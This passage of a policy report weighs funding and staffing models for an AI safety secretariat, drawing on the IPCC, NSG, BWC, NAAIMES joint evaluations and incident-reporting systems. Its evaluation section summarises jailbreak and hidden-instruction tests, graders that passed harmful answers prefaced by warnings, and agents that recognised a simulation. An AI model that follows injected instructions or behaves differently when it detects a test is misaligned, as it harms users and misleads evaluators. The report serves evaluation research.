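The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) hosts the IPCC's small secretariat in Geneva and employs its head, the Secretary. The panel's member governments elect a scientist as Chair. Voluntary contributions from governments supply the entire IPCC Trust Fund, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*. The fund enables officials and scientists from developing countries to take part.

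Much of the IPCC secretariat's work is logistics. For a session in Lima in October 2025, it arranged the venue with the Peruvian government and organised travel. The *Report by the Secretariat* (2026) counts 323 participants, including 224 delegates from 90 countries. The trust fund supported 78 of the participants, including secretariat staff and translators.

Volunteer scientists write the panel's reports, and each gives hundreds of hours, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The article puts the panel's operating budget at about $9 million a year. Governments get large scientific assessments for this sum because universities and research institutes pay for most of the authors' time.

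The IPCC's fund is shrinking. In 2025 it spent CHF 6.9 million and received only CHF 3.8 million, so its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million (IPCC, 2026). Inside Climate News attributes the decline partly to the loss of American funding. By the middle of 2026 the panel had received just 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to a speech by one of its officials quoted by PINA (2026), a Pacific news service. The panel draws up budgets several years ahead, as far as 2028 in one paper (IPCC, 2025), but it cannot know which governments will contribute.

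Views differ on how urgent the IPCC's funding shortfall is. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, expects the money to last through the current cycle of reports, which ends in 2029, except in the worst scenarios. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* (2026) quotes an analysis in which the fund runs out soon without more contributions or spending cuts. At the 2025 rate of loss, CHF 3.1 million a year, the cash would last into 2030, but only into 2028 if the loss doubled. Skea's view therefore depends on costs staying down during the busiest part of the cycle, which the delays so far make doubtful.

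Those delays are political. At the Bangkok session in March 2026, governments again failed to agree on when the main reports should appear. Skea acknowledged that the uncertainty makes the volunteer authors' work harder. The fund also has to pay for the late-night sessions and extra days that long disputes require.

The IPCC cannot punish governments that ignore its findings, but it does not need that power to produce a report. An AI secretariat that collected published research could work similarly. This approach would not be enough for incidents, because developers hold much of the evidence.

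### The Nuclear Suppliers Group: one government as contact point

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow two sets of guidelines when they export nuclear material and related technology. The group has no founding treaty, formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission to the international organisations in Vienna acts as its Point of Contact. The group's *Is the NSG a Formal Intergovernmental Organisation?* lists the mission's tasks as receiving and distributing documents, keeping the official record, announcing meetings and helping the chairs with practical arrangements.

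The arrangement goes back to a 1992 meeting in Warsaw, where Japan offered to take on the work for a new set of export controls at its Vienna mission. *Page 13 from FCO 177-695* (NonPro Archive, 2023) records that Japan asked each of the other governments to name an official at its own Vienna mission as a contact. The governments already had diplomats in Vienna, so most of what the network needed was in place.

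The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Point of Contact has no international head for members to appoint. Japan decides who does the work, and its foreign ministry pays for it. Kazakhstan, which chaired the group in 2019–20, called Japan's mission an "informal secretariat" in a presentation. The contact point has little opportunity to push its own agenda because the chair rotates among governments and the annual plenary makes all decisions by consensus.

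Officials from the participating governments supply the expertise. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a technical group advises on keeping the lists of controlled goods complete and up to date, and licensing and enforcement officers meet to compare how they work. Each government enforces the guidelines through its own export licences. A company that wants to sell a controlled item deals with its national licensing office and may not know that the Point of Contact exists.

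Japan has done this work for more than 30 years, which shows that one government can run a contact point for a long time. Whether the guidelines prevent dangerous exports depends on the licensing offices, not the contact point. For AI, a similar contact point could circulate warnings and keep the list of people to call, but it would have no staff to judge whether two test results are comparable.

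### The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit

The Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention is part of the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. The UN employs its staff, and Atwood counted three of them in 2014. The unit is funded by assessed contributions, so in principle its funding is more secure than that of the IPCC or the FSB.

In March 2017, however, the ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote to warn the other member states that the available money would cover staff contracts only until the end of April. The three countries are the convention's depositaries, meaning they look after the official treaty documents. Their letter, quoted in The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), urged states to pay what they owed, including arrears. The UN had not offered to cover the shortfall. Late payments also endanger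 the treaty's meetings, which the same contributions fund.

The unit also seeks donations. To help African countries put the convention into national law, it sought money through an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction, according to UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*. The European Union paid for an event to mark the convention's 50th anniversary in March 2025, according to UNODA's *Latest Information*. The same page regularly includes notices of contributions to the convention, which show states who has paid but do not compel anyone to pay.

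More recently, a political dispute has done more visible damage than the lack of money. In 2022, states decided to meet for three days each year until 2026 to manage the convention's programme of work, according to a report published by UNODA. Russia then objected to how observers might take part, and without agreement on that point, the meetings could not adopt rules of procedure or discuss anything of substance. CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the convention's meetings, notes that states had not properly discussed the budget or the support unit's annual reports since 2022.

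The unit still does useful work. When a working group on strengthening the convention finished its session in August 2026, the unit sent out a new draft with all the edits within a week, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). A weak support unit also doesn't mean that the treaty has failed. CBW Events (2026) points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many feared, though it acknowledges that many people call the convention weak because it lacks institutions and formal verification. The convention may have helped limit the spread, but the unit's share of the credit would be hard to establish.

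### What separates the stronger arrangements from the weak one

| Body | Staff | Yearly cost and who pays | Who chooses the head | How members are held to commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSB | 38 on average (2025–26) | CHF 15.2 million; BIS pays 98% | Plenary, on the Chair's proposal | Peer reviews and pressure from other regulators |
| FATF | 68 (2024) | About €14.3 million; members' fees and voluntary contributions | Open competition; the head answers to the Plenary | Public ratings, grey list and black list |
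| IPCC | Small office at WMO | CHF 6.9 million from the trust fund (2025); voluntary donors | WMO employs the Secretary | No policy commitments to enforce |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Diplomats at Japan's Vienna mission | No general budget; Japan absorbs the contact point's costs | Japan runs its own mission | National export licensing and discussion among governments |
| Biological weapons support unit | Three (2014) | Assessed contributions and some donations | UN employs the staff | No formal verification |

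A secretariat's financial security depends more on its host than on whether states are legally obliged to pay for it. States are obliged to fund the biological weapons unit but not the FSB, yet the FSB is much more secure. The FSB's host has its own income and is owned by central banks, many of whose governors sit in the FSB's Plenary. The UN employs the biological weapons unit's staff but leaves the unit to bear the risk of late payment. A good host for an AI secretariat would therefore be able to cover the secretariat's costs when contributions fall short, and would have its own reasons for wanting the work done.

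Relying on one such host is risky, because the FSB would have a year to replace almost its entire budget if the BIS gave notice. Having many donors has not protected the IPCC well, because it lost a large one and the others have not filled the gap.

Experts from member countries do much of the small secretariats' work, but they can help only when members have agreed on a task for them. The FATF's assessors have a common method and permission to examine a country's records. States in the Biological Weapons Convention could also lend scientists, but they have not agreed to let anyone check whether they comply. AI institutes could lend skilled testers to a secretariat, but the testers would face the same obstacle if developers refused them access to models or incident logs.

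The FATF also has an advantage over the biological weapons unit because banks and regulators act on its lists, so a poor evaluation can cost a country money. Nobody outside the unit makes a comparable decision based on its records. Politics also plays a part. The FATF has suspended Russia's membership and the Russian authorities have agreed to stay away from the FSB's meetings, but Russia can still hold up the annual meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments may also find it easier to cooperate against money launderers than to open their biological laboratories, so better funding and more staff might not have made the unit much more influential.

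AI lacks anyone who would act on a secretariat's information. A developer that failed to report an incident would lose little if it only received a reminder. It would have more reason to report if a regulator, a large customer or an insurer asked to see its reporting record before approving, buying or insuring its system.

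## What could a secretariat do for safety evaluations?

A regulator, customer or insurer can rely on a safety evaluation only if another competent tester would have got a similar result. Government institutes have worked on this since 2024 through their international network, NAAIMES. Their joint tests show how hard it is to compare results, even among friendly governments, and how much of the work a small office could take over.

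### How NAAIMES works

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Each member takes part through a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

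In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and adopted the current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects a renewed focus on the science of measuring and testing AI. The United Kingdom also became Network Coordinator. The announcement mentions no staff or budget for that role, so the British government presumably pays for it, much as Japan does for the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Unlike Japan's mission, the UK institute employs people who can run tests themselves.

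### What the joint tests found

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines each member's part in the three joint exercises that the network had published by October 2026. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In the American part, which covered 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot's report does not name the other members who contributed.

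In February 2025 the network tested whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. Singapore led this work with Japan's help, and the United Kingdom led a separate strand on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual strand. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Another language model graded the answers, then human reviewers who knew each language graded them again.

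On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not specify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

The automated grader was a large source of error. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Japan's institute broke down the grades for 400 answers from one model. Its reviewers found 81 of them unacceptable, but the grader passed 40 of those. The model behaved acceptably 90% of the time by the grader's count and 80% by the reviewers' count, so two institutes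 could have published different results for the same answers.

Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. French and English reviewers read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French reviewers thought the answers were detailed enough to act on. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found that some prompts about wrongdoing made no sense under Canadian law. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

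In July 2025 the network moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or web search. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom again led one on cybersecurity. The nine members other than the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 156 fraud and leakage tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

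Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group involved carelessness rather than malice, such as a request to post a set of tweets, one of which included a password. A larger closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. A smaller open-weight model passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%.

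These pass rates are lower than those in the multilingual exercise, but they do not measure safety alone. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the careless tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An incompetent agent could therefore look unsafe, and an institute that scored competence separately would report a different pass rate.

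Testing agents also made grading harder. One automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. In one task, the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as harmless. The test environment also caused problems. Agents tried to use GitHub's normal search syntax on a simulated version of the code-sharing site that did not accept it. A few agents also showed signs of realising that they were in a simulation.

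Some members ran their own variations. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, in eleven steps from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on safety. France rewrote the automated grader's instructions because under the original ones the grader had to work out something the testers already knew. Experiments like South Korea's help anyone writing common rules, since the rules can be less strict about a setting that makes little difference.

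Members provided most of the labour. For the agentic exercise, they translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and their staff reviewed the results. But Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore then ran on its own platform and scored by its own methods. Canada also has no recorded model runs in any exercise, so national wealth does not explain the pattern. The reports may leave some work out, and they do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger part. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand.

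A secretariat without its own funding can borrow translators and reviewers from its members for a specific exercise, much as the Financial Action Task Force borrows assessors from governments. But if it could not pay for computing, it would depend on whichever institute offered to run the models, and that institute would have the most influence over the results.

### Did the United States withdraw?

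The United States helped lead the joint testing pilot in 2024, contributed only to the analysis of the cybersecurity results in February 2025, and took no part in the agentic exercise that July. Rost (2026) goes further than this evidence supports in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writing that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that the network's coordinating function is increasingly nominal as a result.

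The United States stayed in the network, however. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a US government page, confirms that CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. AISI still listed the United States as a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

Nobody has published a reason why the United States did not take part in the agentic exercise. In June 2025, a month before the exercise, the US commerce secretary told CAISI to work on AI security and voluntary industry standards, which may have made joint testing a low priority. The network had published no further exercise by October 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether the United States missed one exercise or had stopped joining them.

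Rost's worry is still reasonable. Many of the leading developers are American, and joint tests lose much of their value if the American institute helps only with guidance. NIST also lists "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of US participation. That would make it hard to present a secretariat built on NAAIMES to China as neutral.

### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the network published the conclusions of the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Before they start, evaluators should decide what they are measuring and whether they want to know a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for errors and state how uncertain they are. They should report each evaluation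 separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures.

These are sensible principles, but two institutes could follow all of them and still produce results that nobody can compare. The members left several harder questions open:

- Does every evaluation need a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money, staff and time are short?
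- Which details should they publish, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone?

The question about templates matters most for a secretariat, because it would have to compare reports from different institutes. Individual members have since written about some of the other questions. France's institute, for example, advises evaluators with few resources to ask what decision a result would affect, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

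In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, which is much more specific than the San Diego principles. Its most useful distinction is between producing a model's answers and scoring them. Scoring should always follow the same criteria, or the comparison is between graders rather than models. Prompts and settings can vary when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another.

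Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model does well, a process called elicitation, and then report its score on the same questions, which exaggerates the result. To avoid this, the guidance recommends trying out ideas on two to five questions, using 70–80% of the set for adjustments and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It also recommends running each question several times, comparing automated grades with human ones on a sample, and keeping full logs with the model's version and provider.

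But the guidance covers only automated tests that use existing question sets. It leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, so it doesn't cover the main subjects of the network's last two exercises. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which is where disagreements between institutes are likely to begin. Members took seven months after San Diego to finish this part, and the next part will cover agents.

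### Why two institutes can disagree about one model

Careful institutes report different scores partly because they word prompts differently. One institute may also have given the model better tools or spent weeks adjusting the set-up.

The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its reported score. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task and the attempts are independent, an institute that allows one attempt will report a score of about 30%. An institute that allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 83%, because the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Both figures are correct. The first is closer to what an ordinary user would see, but an attacker may be able to keep trying.

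A model's evaluation score also depends on the computing budget. Many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning generally raises the score but costs more. An institute with little money may therefore rate a model as less dangerous than a richer institute would. If a secretariat compared scores from the two institutes without accounting for their budgets, it could wrongly attribute the effect of spending to the models themselves.

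The language of a test can also affect its results. In the multilingual exercise, Japan's institute found that hidden or conflicting instructions defeated one model's safeguards in 63.7% of cases in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. Even a careful translation may not produce an equivalent test, because names, laws and customs differ.

The institutes may also be testing slightly different versions of a model. Companies that run a model for customers sometimes compress it to save money or limit how much text it can read at once, and they can change these settings without changing the model's name. One institute may test the model with safeguards switched off while another tests the public version. The network's guidance suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This helps detect a faulty set-up, though the developer's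 score may also be wrong.

### How large a gap could be chance?

Even if two institutes used identical methods, their scores would differ somewhat by chance. For a test with *n* independent tasks and a pass rate of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or 9.8 percentage points. The confidence interval for a reported score of 50% is therefore roughly 40% to 60%.

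Suppose that one institute reports 54% and the other 46%. Both scores are uncertain, so the margin for the 8-point difference is larger than for either score alone, at 9.8 × √2, or about 14 points. If the model's true pass rate were 50% in both tests, a gap of 8 points or more would appear more than a quarter of the time. Each institute would need about 300 tasks for an 8-point gap to exceed the margin.

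This calculation assumes that each institute drew its own tasks from a larger pool. If both used the same 100 tasks, a secretariat could learn more by comparing the results task by task. Suppose the institutes got different results on only ten tasks, and the model passed nine of those at the first institute and the other one at the second. The overall gap is again 8 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, so something in the method probably differed. If they disagreed on 40 tasks, split 24 to 16, the gap would still be 8 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. A secretariat that received only the overall scores could not tell these two cases apart.

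The network's own tests were too small to detect small differences reliably. In the agentic exercise, with 156 tasks and an average pass rate of 46%, the margin of error for one language was about 8 points. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once and warn against relying on exact figures. Under a rule of thumb in the July 2026 guidance, an evaluator with 100 questions would keep only 20 to 30 for the final score, which gives a margin of 18 to 22 points. Evaluators with few questions may need to find more.

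None of these margins covers systematic errors. The grader that passed half of the unacceptable Japanese answers would probably make the same mistake on a test of a thousand questions, so a larger test would narrow the margin without correcting the error.

### What a secretariat could standardise

A secretariat could write common rules for many of these steps and ask institutes to record what they did. It would have much less control over access to the models.

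| Step | What a secretariat could standardise | What it would need from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks and translations | Version numbers, translation rules and checks by native speakers | Institutes' private questions |
| Prompts and tools | A common starting set-up and a record of changes | Technical staff to build and repair the set-up |
| Attempts and computing budget | The number of attempts, how they count and a spending limit | Money for computing and enough use of the model |
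| Grading | Scoring criteria, human checks and reporting of disagreements | Reviewers who know the subject and language |
| Model version | A record of the version, provider and test date | Access to unreleased versions and notice of changes |
| Safeguards | A record of whether they were on or off | A version with the safeguards switched off |
| Results | One report form, with margins of error and task-by-task results | Institutes' permission to share detailed logs |

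Institutes can provide much of what is in the last column, but only developers can grant access to closed models before release or with safeguards off. A secretariat would be in an even weaker position than the UK institute, which, as Rost points out, depends on companies' goodwill because it cannot demand access or block the release of a model.

Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. Anyone with enough computing power can run a fixed copy, so institutes can be sure they are testing the same model. This makes open-weight models suitable for checking whether a common method works. But many of the most capable models are closed, and a method that gives consistent results on a downloaded model may not do so on one that the developer keeps updating.

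A secretariat could still help with closed models by arranging repeat tests. If one institute already had access, the secretariat could ask the developer to let a second institute run the same tasks, or ask the second institute to regrade the first one's logs. Regrading requires no further access to the model and would have exposed the ten-point difference in the Japanese results, but it would not reveal a faulty set-up. The developer or the first institute would have to agree to share the logs, and some logs might contain dangerous information.

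### Would shared tests leak or become outdated?

One objection to common methods is that they could spoil the tests. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, and a model trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on new ones. Each additional institute that holds the questions makes a leak more likely. Singapore has already published the questions from the network's multilingual exercise in an open repository for others to use.

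A secretariat can reduce this risk by sharing procedures without sharing questions. Institutes could agree on how to choose tasks, count attempts and score answers while each kept its own private set of questions, as the network's guidance allows. But outsiders cannot check the quality of private questions, and scores are harder to compare when the questions differ. Two institutes could exchange their sets in confidence and publish a few examples. Complete secrecy is impossible when an institute tests a closed model through its developer's service, because the questions must be sent to the developer's computers.

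The more serious danger is that everyone adopts a bad test. If ten institutes use the same flawed grader, they will all reach the same wrong result, and their agreement will make it more convincing. Automation makes the problem worse by encouraging evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. Adan and colleagues also found that the graders in the agentic exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya had little control over the grading. The people most likely to notice the errors had little say in the method, though the evidence does not prove that this caused them.

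A secretariat could give every test an expiry date. It could also require some members to check each test by a different method, as France and South Korea did on a small scale. When a new test replaced an old one, institutes could run both for one round so that earlier results remained usable. These rules would help, but deciding whether a replacement is better takes technical judgement. Administrative staff could remind members when a test was due for review, but members would have to lend experts to do the review.

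A small secretariat should begin with a common form for reporting results and leave the choice of tests to the institutes. The form would record the model version, prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget, language, grading method and the result for each task, identified by a code number. It would not reveal private questions. Institutes already have most of this information in their logs, so they would mainly need time to fill in the form and get permission to send it.

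## What do incident reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and public health show?

Institutes can plan a safety evaluation and agree beforehand how to report it, but incidents are unplanned, and the people who know most about them may have reasons to keep quiet. Aviation, nuclear power and public health have worked on this problem for decades. Their systems differ in who reports, who reads the reports and what happens to the reporter.

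### Aviation: reports from individuals to a neutral agency

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

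The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. On an early form, the FAA offered not to take disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that this would put people off, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it. A report now goes through these steps:

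1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a form, or an airline forwards a report from its internal system.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. They pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. The analysts group reports about the same event and may telephone the reporter for details.
4. NASA sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details and destroys the original.
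5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. Selected reports go into a public database and a monthly newsletter.

The receipt is valuable because it comes with immunity from some penalties. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still learn of a violation from another source and record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and they filed a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or people with another violation in the previous five years. Reporting is voluntary, so the ten-day limit is only a condition of the waiver. The FAA also promises not to seek reporters' identities, and it knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

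ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the US government's budget office, puts the contract for processing the reports at about $3 million a year, nearly all of it for labour. That is about $24 for each of the roughly 126,000 reports expected a year.

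The cost is low partly because most reports get only a brief look. In an older InvestigateWest article, the programme's director said it had a team of about ten part-time experts and that its funding had been flat since 1997. The team fully processed only 20% of reports. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 250 reports.

An AI scheme would receive far fewer reports, so each would probably cost more than $24. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, which it expects to receive about 4,000 reports a year. It gives the same approximate cost for that system, about $3 million a year, or $750 per report. Most of the money pays for keeping experts available, however many reports arrive.

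Incident reports can change practice. In 2023, for example, NASA alerted the FAA to a problem with the chart for a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits, at a navigation beacon called GIPPER. The FAA confirmed that the published chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the loop, and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023. In another case that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

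NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to much larger changes, including the 1981 Sterile Cockpit Rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. However, other evidence also contributed to that rule, and NASA is assessing its own programme. The chart case is better evidence of ASRS's influence because the organisation responsible for the error admitted it.

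### Nuclear power: reports between governments

Countries exchange reports through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run jointly. Its 35 participating countries include China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, according to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020).

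Each country appoints a national coordinator. Plants already have to report hazards to their national regulator, and the coordinator picks out events that would interest other countries. Participation is voluntary, and so is reporting any particular event. If the information is urgent, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month of the event. The main report follows and describes the event, its causes, the corrective actions and the lessons for other plants.

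The system's early guidelines gave the secretariat a simple but useful role. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*, countries were to send detailed reports within three months as a rule, and the NEA was to forward them within three working days. If the secretariat heard elsewhere about an incident that seemed to meet the reporting criteria, it could also approach the country concerned. Countries without a nuclear plant could receive reports as observers if they promised to contribute once they had one.

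The reports are not public. Only people who need the information for their work get a password, and the early guidelines let a country limit a sensitive report to named recipients. NEA and IAEA argue that restricting access encourages openness within the industry. The system gives individual reporters no immunity, since their own country's regulator already knows about the event.

Participants receive email notices of new reports, access to a searchable database of more than 4,300 events, and periodic studies of what the events have in common. Of the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, 62% involved human performance. National coordinators also meet every year. At the autumn 2025 meeting, they gave more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025).

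Of these systems, this one most resembles the hosted secretariats described earlier. Two existing organisations maintain the database and arrange the meetings, and each country pays for investigating and writing up its own events. A weakness of this arrangement is that countries can quietly do less. They submitted 231 reports in 1985 but about 80 a year in the 2010s. The fall could reflect fewer serious events, more selective coordinators or less effort. NEA and IAEA warn against treating the number of reports as a measure of safety.

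Sharing a lesson does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Events similar to those in earlier reports continued to occur in 2015–17, and the NEA and IAEA infer from this that nuclear plants had not always carried out corrective actions effectively.

### Nuclear power: operators who check one another

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) deals with that last problem more directly. Its members, the organisations that run nuclear plants, founded it in May 1989 because, according to WANO's *Our history*, the Chernobyl accident had shown that an event at one plant affected every plant.

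Event reporting was WANO's first programme. Peter Prozesky, then its chief executive, told the EPRI Journal (2017) that every member had to report plant events that met defined criteria. WANO analyses the reports and sends the lessons to all members. When an event is likely to make the news, it also sends members' chief executives a short early notification of its cause and consequences, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

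WANO puts its most important lessons into Significant Operating Experience Reports. Its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* says that members are expected to carry out the recommendations, and that visiting teams check whether their measures work. These visits are peer reviews, in which industry experts inspect a colleague's plant. By 2017 WANO was reviewing plants every four years and then giving the operator's chief executive a confidential numerical score. Prozesky wanted chief executives to discuss their scores with one another.

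WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* defends confidentiality as necessary for evaluating members' performance, though the association was starting to publish more of its less sensitive material. Because of this confidentiality, outsiders have to take much of WANO's success on trust. They can see that the procedure connects reports to inspections, but not how often an inspection gets a slow operator to act.

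WANO also took time to develop its procedures. It carried out its first peer review in 1992 and issued its first Significant Operating Experience Report in 1998, nine years after its founding.

### Public health: a treaty with a 24-hour deadline

Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become international health emergencies. This is a legal duty, unlike reporting nuclear plant events to the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). Each country has a National Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at all times.

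When a local or regional authority reports an urgent event, the national government has 48 hours to assess it. If the event qualifies, the focal point has another 24 hours to notify WHO, according to slides from WHO (2023). An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria, according to PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notification in every case.

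A government that is unsure can consult WHO in confidence. Governments must also report health risks they detect outside their own territory, for example through an infected traveller, within 24 hours of receiving the evidence. WHO can therefore learn of an outbreak in more than one way.

The Regulations also let WHO use unofficial sources, and it searches for them constantly. The slides give monthly averages of about 1,000 relevant signals and 35 new events. From these, WHO produces about ten notices for focal points on a restricted website and five public bulletins. Governments that report get confidential advice and possibly help, but no protection from other countries' travel bans.

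The International Health Regulations (IHR) system depends on each country's laws and organisation. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* states that a focal point needs staff, resources, and either authority or access to someone who has it. These arrangements are complicated even in a well-organised country. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* has to cover a health agency, a ministry, the devolved governments and the overseas territories.

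### How the 24-hour system failed in Wuhan

Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual cases of pneumonia in December 2019. WHO first heard of them on 31 December, when its office in China found a public notice on the website of the city's health commission and its monitoring staff saw a post on ProMED, a disease-alert service. China had not notified WHO. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020, and they replied on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

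In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, found that the formal procedures for reporting outbreaks and declaring emergencies were too slow. It thought that WHO could have declared COVID-19 an emergency at its committee's first meeting, on 22 January 2020, and that many governments then wasted February waiting to see what would happen. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to investigate at short notice.

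The second review, by a committee that examined the Health Regulations themselves, found that many focal points lacked the authority and capacity to do their job. In 2024, WHO's members amended the Regulations to require each country to have a national authority that coordinates their implementation. They rejected a proposal for an intermediate alert below the level of an international emergency. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, and a WHO notice (2024) gives September 2026 as the date for countries not bound by earlier amendments.

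A legal deadline was therefore not enough to make a government with reasons for caution report promptly. WHO's searches of public sources worked better, but they would have worked less well if Wuhan's health commission had published nothing. A secretariat for AI incidents would often have less public information to find, because an incident inside a company's computers may leave no public trace.

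### What each system depends on

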